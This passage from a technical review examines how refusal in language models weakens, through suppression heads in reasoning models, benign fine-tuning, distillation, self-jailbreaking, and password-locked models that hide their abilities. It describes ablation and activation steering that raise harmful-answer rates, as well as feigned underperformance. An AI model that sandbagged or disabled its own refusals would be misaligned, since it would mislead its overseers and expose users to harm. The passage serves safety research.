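In the example at the start of this section, the model that only suppresses the fact has a margin of −2 because a push of 12 opposes knowledge worth 10. A newly initialized student of that model can reach the same margin with a push of 2 and no knowledge. Its condition number would be 1, compared with 11 for the teacher, and weakening its push would not reveal the fact. Lee and colleagues didn't measure these components in their students, but the students relearned slowly, as one would expect if the hidden ability had not transferred.

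Rounding should also be less of a threat to such a student, because it began with random weights and has no earlier version that had the knowledge. In an ordinary unlearned model, rounding can erase the small difference between the model and that earlier version. The retrained news model, which also never had the knowledge, showed no large recovery when rounded to 4 bits.

Distillation could also turn a feigned weakness into a real one. If someone distilled a password-locked model on text without the password, the student would probably copy the poor performance and lack the hidden skill. The student's test results would then reflect its own ability but understate the teacher's.

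All of this depends on the student's starting weights. Developers often distill into a model that has already been pretrained, as with many distilled reasoning models (the next section covers their refusals). Such a student already has knowledge and abilities of its own, and imitating the teacher may only hide them. This happened to the student that started from the Korean-speaking model's weights, even though its teacher had never learned Korean.

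## Refusal after reasoning training and further fine-tuning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers train some of these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that reaches a correct result, and others by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. Some reasoning models answer harmful requests that comparable chat models refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues found in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) that an internal refusal signal can stay strong while such a model reasons, then drop just before it answers. They traced the drop to attention heads that suppress refusal.

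### A drop just before the answer

Yin and colleagues tracked refusal with a probe that reads the running state after the last layer:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the running state at one token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The score is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. They trained the probe on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, using the last token before the answer. It classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

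In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning, leveled off about as high as in well-aligned models, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better aligned, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret than the drop. The probe's two groups of examples differ in harmfulness as well as refusal, so a high score may partly mean that the model represents the request as harmful. The probe's training data also came only from the last token before the answer, so the probe is more reliable there than in the middle of the reasoning.

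### Scoring and removing single heads

To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues took each head's output at the final tokens, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and passed the result through the probe without σ:

head score = w · (head's output) + b

This is the head's direct effect on refusal, apart from the constant b, which is the same for every head and so doesn't change the ranking. A small share of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads.

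Switching off 3% of heads, chosen from those that push against refusal, cut harmful answers to below 10%. The refusal score more than doubled when 10% were switched off. The paper is unclear about whether these are percentages of all heads or only of those that push against refusal. The Llama model tested has 1,024 heads, so 3% of the total would be about 31.

These heads pass the earlier test for real opposition, because removing part of N strengthened refusal. But the harmful-answer rate alone doesn't show whether the removal had side effects, since a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense also gives few harmful answers. Yin and colleagues measured answers only after removing 1% or 3% of heads, because removing more can make the text incoherent. They also left out the groups of neurons, which may oppose or support refusal as well.

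### Did reasoning training create these heads?

Yin and colleagues sort their models by training method:

| Trained by reinforcement learning | Distilled from a stronger reasoner |
|---|---|
| QwQ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Qwen3-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | RealSafe-R1-7B |
| Hermes 4 | RealSafe-R1-8B |

The researchers' most detailed analysis of the drop covers two distilled models, while the two models they name as nearly free of it are not distilled. The models also differ in their starting weights and safety training, so this comparison doesn't show that distillation causes the drop. The researchers didn't trace the suppressing heads before reasoning training, so it is also unclear whether that training created them. The heads could have existed earlier, like the neurons in chat models that already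 opposed true-or-false verdicts before chat training.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, come closer to a controlled test. They trained the same base models to refuse using example replies, replies with written reasoning about safety, or preferred and rejected replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, one late head pushed against refusal after all three methods, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15 respectively. Because the same head appears each time, it may well come from the base model, and training seems to change its strength. But this is a guess, since the paper gives no value for the base model.

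In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, a late group of neurons strongly opposed refusal (−0.36) after training with written reasoning, while the late groups supported refusal after the other two methods. Reasoning data can therefore change which components oppose refusal. Harmful answers on one benchmark still fell from 33.3% in the base model to 4.3% after reasoning training, so this change didn't make the model less safe overall.

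### Where in the reasoning refusal fails

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead locates the failure at the first generated token. It compared three distilled models with chat models from the same families. While the models read a harmful prompt, the refusal signal was partly similar in both kinds. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped in the distilled ones. The distilled models nearly always open with a word like "Okay", even when they later refuse.

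The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the model will comply. One model also showed the drop on harmless prompts. But the first token does affect the outcome. Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" lowered the rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The two accounts can both be right. The signal could fall when the reasoning begins, recover as the model considers the request, and fall again before the answer. The studies also measure the signal differently. Yin and colleagues use a probe on the last layer, while *First Token Matters* averages over all layers and derives its directions from heads that support refusal in the chat models.

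Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found less evidence of late changes in whether a model will refuse. They could predict the final refusal from the running state at the first token of the reasoning, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. When they cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and generated several answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. However, two of their four models come from the Qwen3 and Phi families, which showed little or no late drop, so the results don't directly conflict with Yin and colleagues'.

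The end of the reasoning does not always weaken refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how strongly components push toward refusal and found stronger pushes at the start of the visible answer, whether or not the model had reasoned first. The written reasoning can also support refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse the distilled Llama model's refusals by changing its internal activations. They succeeded in 39% of cases with the original reasoning in place and in 70% with it removed.

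A model can also reason its way out of refusing, which is a different failure from a late drop. Yong and Bach (*Self-Jailbreaking*, 2026) found that after harmless training on math or code, models sometimes invent innocent explanations for a harmful request and then answer it.

### Repair with 700 examples

Yin and colleagues used the drop to choose data for repairing the models. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they calculated

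drop = refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score just before the answer

and fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest drops. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in two distilled models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-8B, direct requests | Qwen-7B, direct requests | Llama-8B, second benchmark | Qwen-7B, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
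| All examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The repair used 1.7% of the data according to the paper's abstract, but 1.3% according to its introduction. The results support the higher figure, since 700 of 40,000 examples is 1.75%. The introduction also reports that harmful answers fell below 5%, but the table shows 3% to 6%.

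A small repair set restored most refusals, which suggests that the models still had much of what they needed to refuse. It is less clear whether choosing the examples by the size of the drop matters. The other selections in the table are far larger, so a fair test would also fine-tune on 700 random safety examples.

### Refusal lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Models can also refuse less often after fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless training data can weaken safety. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with refusing.

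*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first idea on 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. It counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 versions. General instruction data usually weakened refusal, while math and medical questions rarely did. Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened it in all 21 versions trained on that data with the lighter kind of fine-tuning, by a median of 22 percentage points.

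The type of training data does not reliably predict whether refusals survive, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of refusal after training on the same collection of math problems that Cao and colleagues used. The affected models include Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the training recipe could explain the conflicting results.

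To test for forgetting, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained, where 1 means no change.

| Reading | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| At the last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the reply | 0.38 | 0.87 |
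| Just before the reply, with a newly trained probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Just before the reply, for the length of the request | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so forgetting what is harmful doesn't explain the lost refusals. But the separation between the two just before the reply shrank, and it shrank more in versions that complied more (a correlation of −0.87). The last row shows that fine-tuning also disturbs other information at this position, but that disturbance is less closely correlated with refusal.

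A small original margin for refusing doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Within a model, the original probe scores barely predicted which harmful requests it would later answer (0.45 to 0.68, not far from guessing). The scores after fine-tuning were much better predictors (0.70 to 0.96). This evidence is indirect because the probe measures harmfulness, not the margin for refusing. Cao and colleagues also don't claim that the change just before the reply causes the lost refusals.

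### The argument that models resist alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer the more general explanation that a model tends to return to what it learned from its largest dataset. They start from the fact that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

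A model trained on several datasets then acts as one compressor for all of them. Because its capacity is limited, it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well. Ji and colleagues derive what happens when someone adds a little new data, and compare the result to springs joined end to end. If F stands for the pull on the springs,

F ∝ size of a dataset × change in the model's divergence from that dataset

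Safety training should wear off much faster than pretraining because it uses much less data, just as the same pull stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a disturbance that changes the model's divergence from the pretraining data by 0.0001 changes its divergence from the safety data by about 1.

The main weakness of the argument is that it treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together. In the derivation, the model's probabilities come from a size-weighted average:

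combined probability = (size₁ × p₁ + size₂ × p₂) / (size₁ + size₂)

If 999 texts comply with a request and one refuses, the formula gives a combined refusal probability of only 0.1%. Yet real models refuse most harmful requests after safety training on relatively little data. Developers train on that data last, and the formula does not account for the order of training. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of text, an assumption that Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation.

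The experiments test two predictions. For the first, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each version on the output of the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's output gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only barely, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions' output may also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull toward pretraining.

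For the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The effect of pretraining fits the theory, but the effect of safe examples is harder to reconcile with it. In the formula, a larger safety dataset acts as a stiffer spring, so the same disturbance should change it less. Ji and colleagues attribute the faster decline to the model's greater distance from its pretrained state. Training on unsafe examples also teaches unsafe behavior directly, so a return to pretrained behavior is hard to separate from ordinary learning. Training on harmless data would be a cleaner test.

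### Freezing the units that support refusal

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the parts that support it, keeping those parts fixed should help preserve it. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) looked for neurons and channels whose activity varies much more on safety prompts than on ordinary tasks. When they deleted the 1.3% most specific to safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of harmful answers without a system prompt rose from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.3 points. Deleting 1.4% in Llama-3-8B raised the rate of harmful answers from 29% to 93%.

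Li and Kim report that freezing certain safety-critical units during fine-tuning let models learn new tasks and stay safe. This appears to contradict Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which a Llama model lost its refusals even with 67% of its weights frozen. However, Li and Kim froze whole units, whereas Wei and colleagues froze individual weights, so other weights in the same neuron could still change.

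If freezing works, that would suggest that changes to P matter, but it wouldn't rule out changes to N. A unit that supports refusal on harmful prompts may do something else on other prompts, and freezing it could also limit how far the model moves toward compliance.

### Safety training that reaches only the first tokens

Another explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far a safety-trained Llama model's token probabilities differed from those of its base model. On harmful requests, the divergence was about 1.8 at the first tokens and fell to about 0.5 later in the reply. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal, partly because they influence everything that follows.

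If this is right, fine-tuning has to change only a few words to undo refusal. Reasoning training could do so by accident, since it replaces the usual opening of a reply with "Okay". Extending safety training to later tokens should then make refusal sturdier. Bach and colleagues did this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned it on harmless data. A measure of harmfulness was 4.4 afterward, compared with 21.4 without the extra training. (The paper calls this measure a rejection rate but seems to treat lower values as better.)

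Shallow training can't be the whole explanation. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Starting each reply with refusal wording halved that rate. The opening words matter a great deal, but many replies still became harmful after opening with a refusal.

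### Which side of the balance changed?

The first-token explanation accounts for where refusal fails, but not for whether the push toward it weakened or the push against it strengthened. Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this, having converted the model's running state after each layer into word scores and tracked refusing and complying words separately. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of complying words rose earlier and higher.

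This favors the explanation that the push against refusal became stronger, but it doesn't settle the question. Only the difference between the two groups' scores matters, so one group's scores mean little by themselves. The scores of complying words could also rise because components that used to suppress them became weaker, which would be a loss of P.

Guo and colleagues also found that the probability of refusal text had become much more sensitive to weight changes in the last layer. The largest mean squared sensitivity rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a comparison model. They see this as a reason refusal is fragile. But this sensitivity normally grows when a model assigns a text lower probability, so the increase may partly result from the lost refusals.

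An invented example shows which measurements would separate the two explanations. In both fine-tuned models below, the margin has fallen from 2 to −1.

| | Original | Push for refusing weakened | Push against refusing strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| N | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Margin | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Margin after halving N | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Margin with the original P restored | 2 | 2 | −1 |
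| Margin with the original N restored | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Halving N restores refusal in both models. Yin and colleagues' ablations therefore show that opposing heads exist, but not that those heads grew stronger. A probe like Cao and colleagues' can't distinguish the two cases either, because it measures the combined result of both sides.

Restoring one side at a time would distinguish them. Researchers could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request, copy only the supporting components' outputs from the original into the fine-tuned model, and then repeat this with only the opposing components' outputs. Guo and colleagues copied activations between the two models and found the largest effect in the last layer, but they copied the whole running state, which already contains both sides. To test each side separately, researchers would also have to hold the other side fixed,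 in case it adjusts to the change as GPT-2's suppressing heads did.
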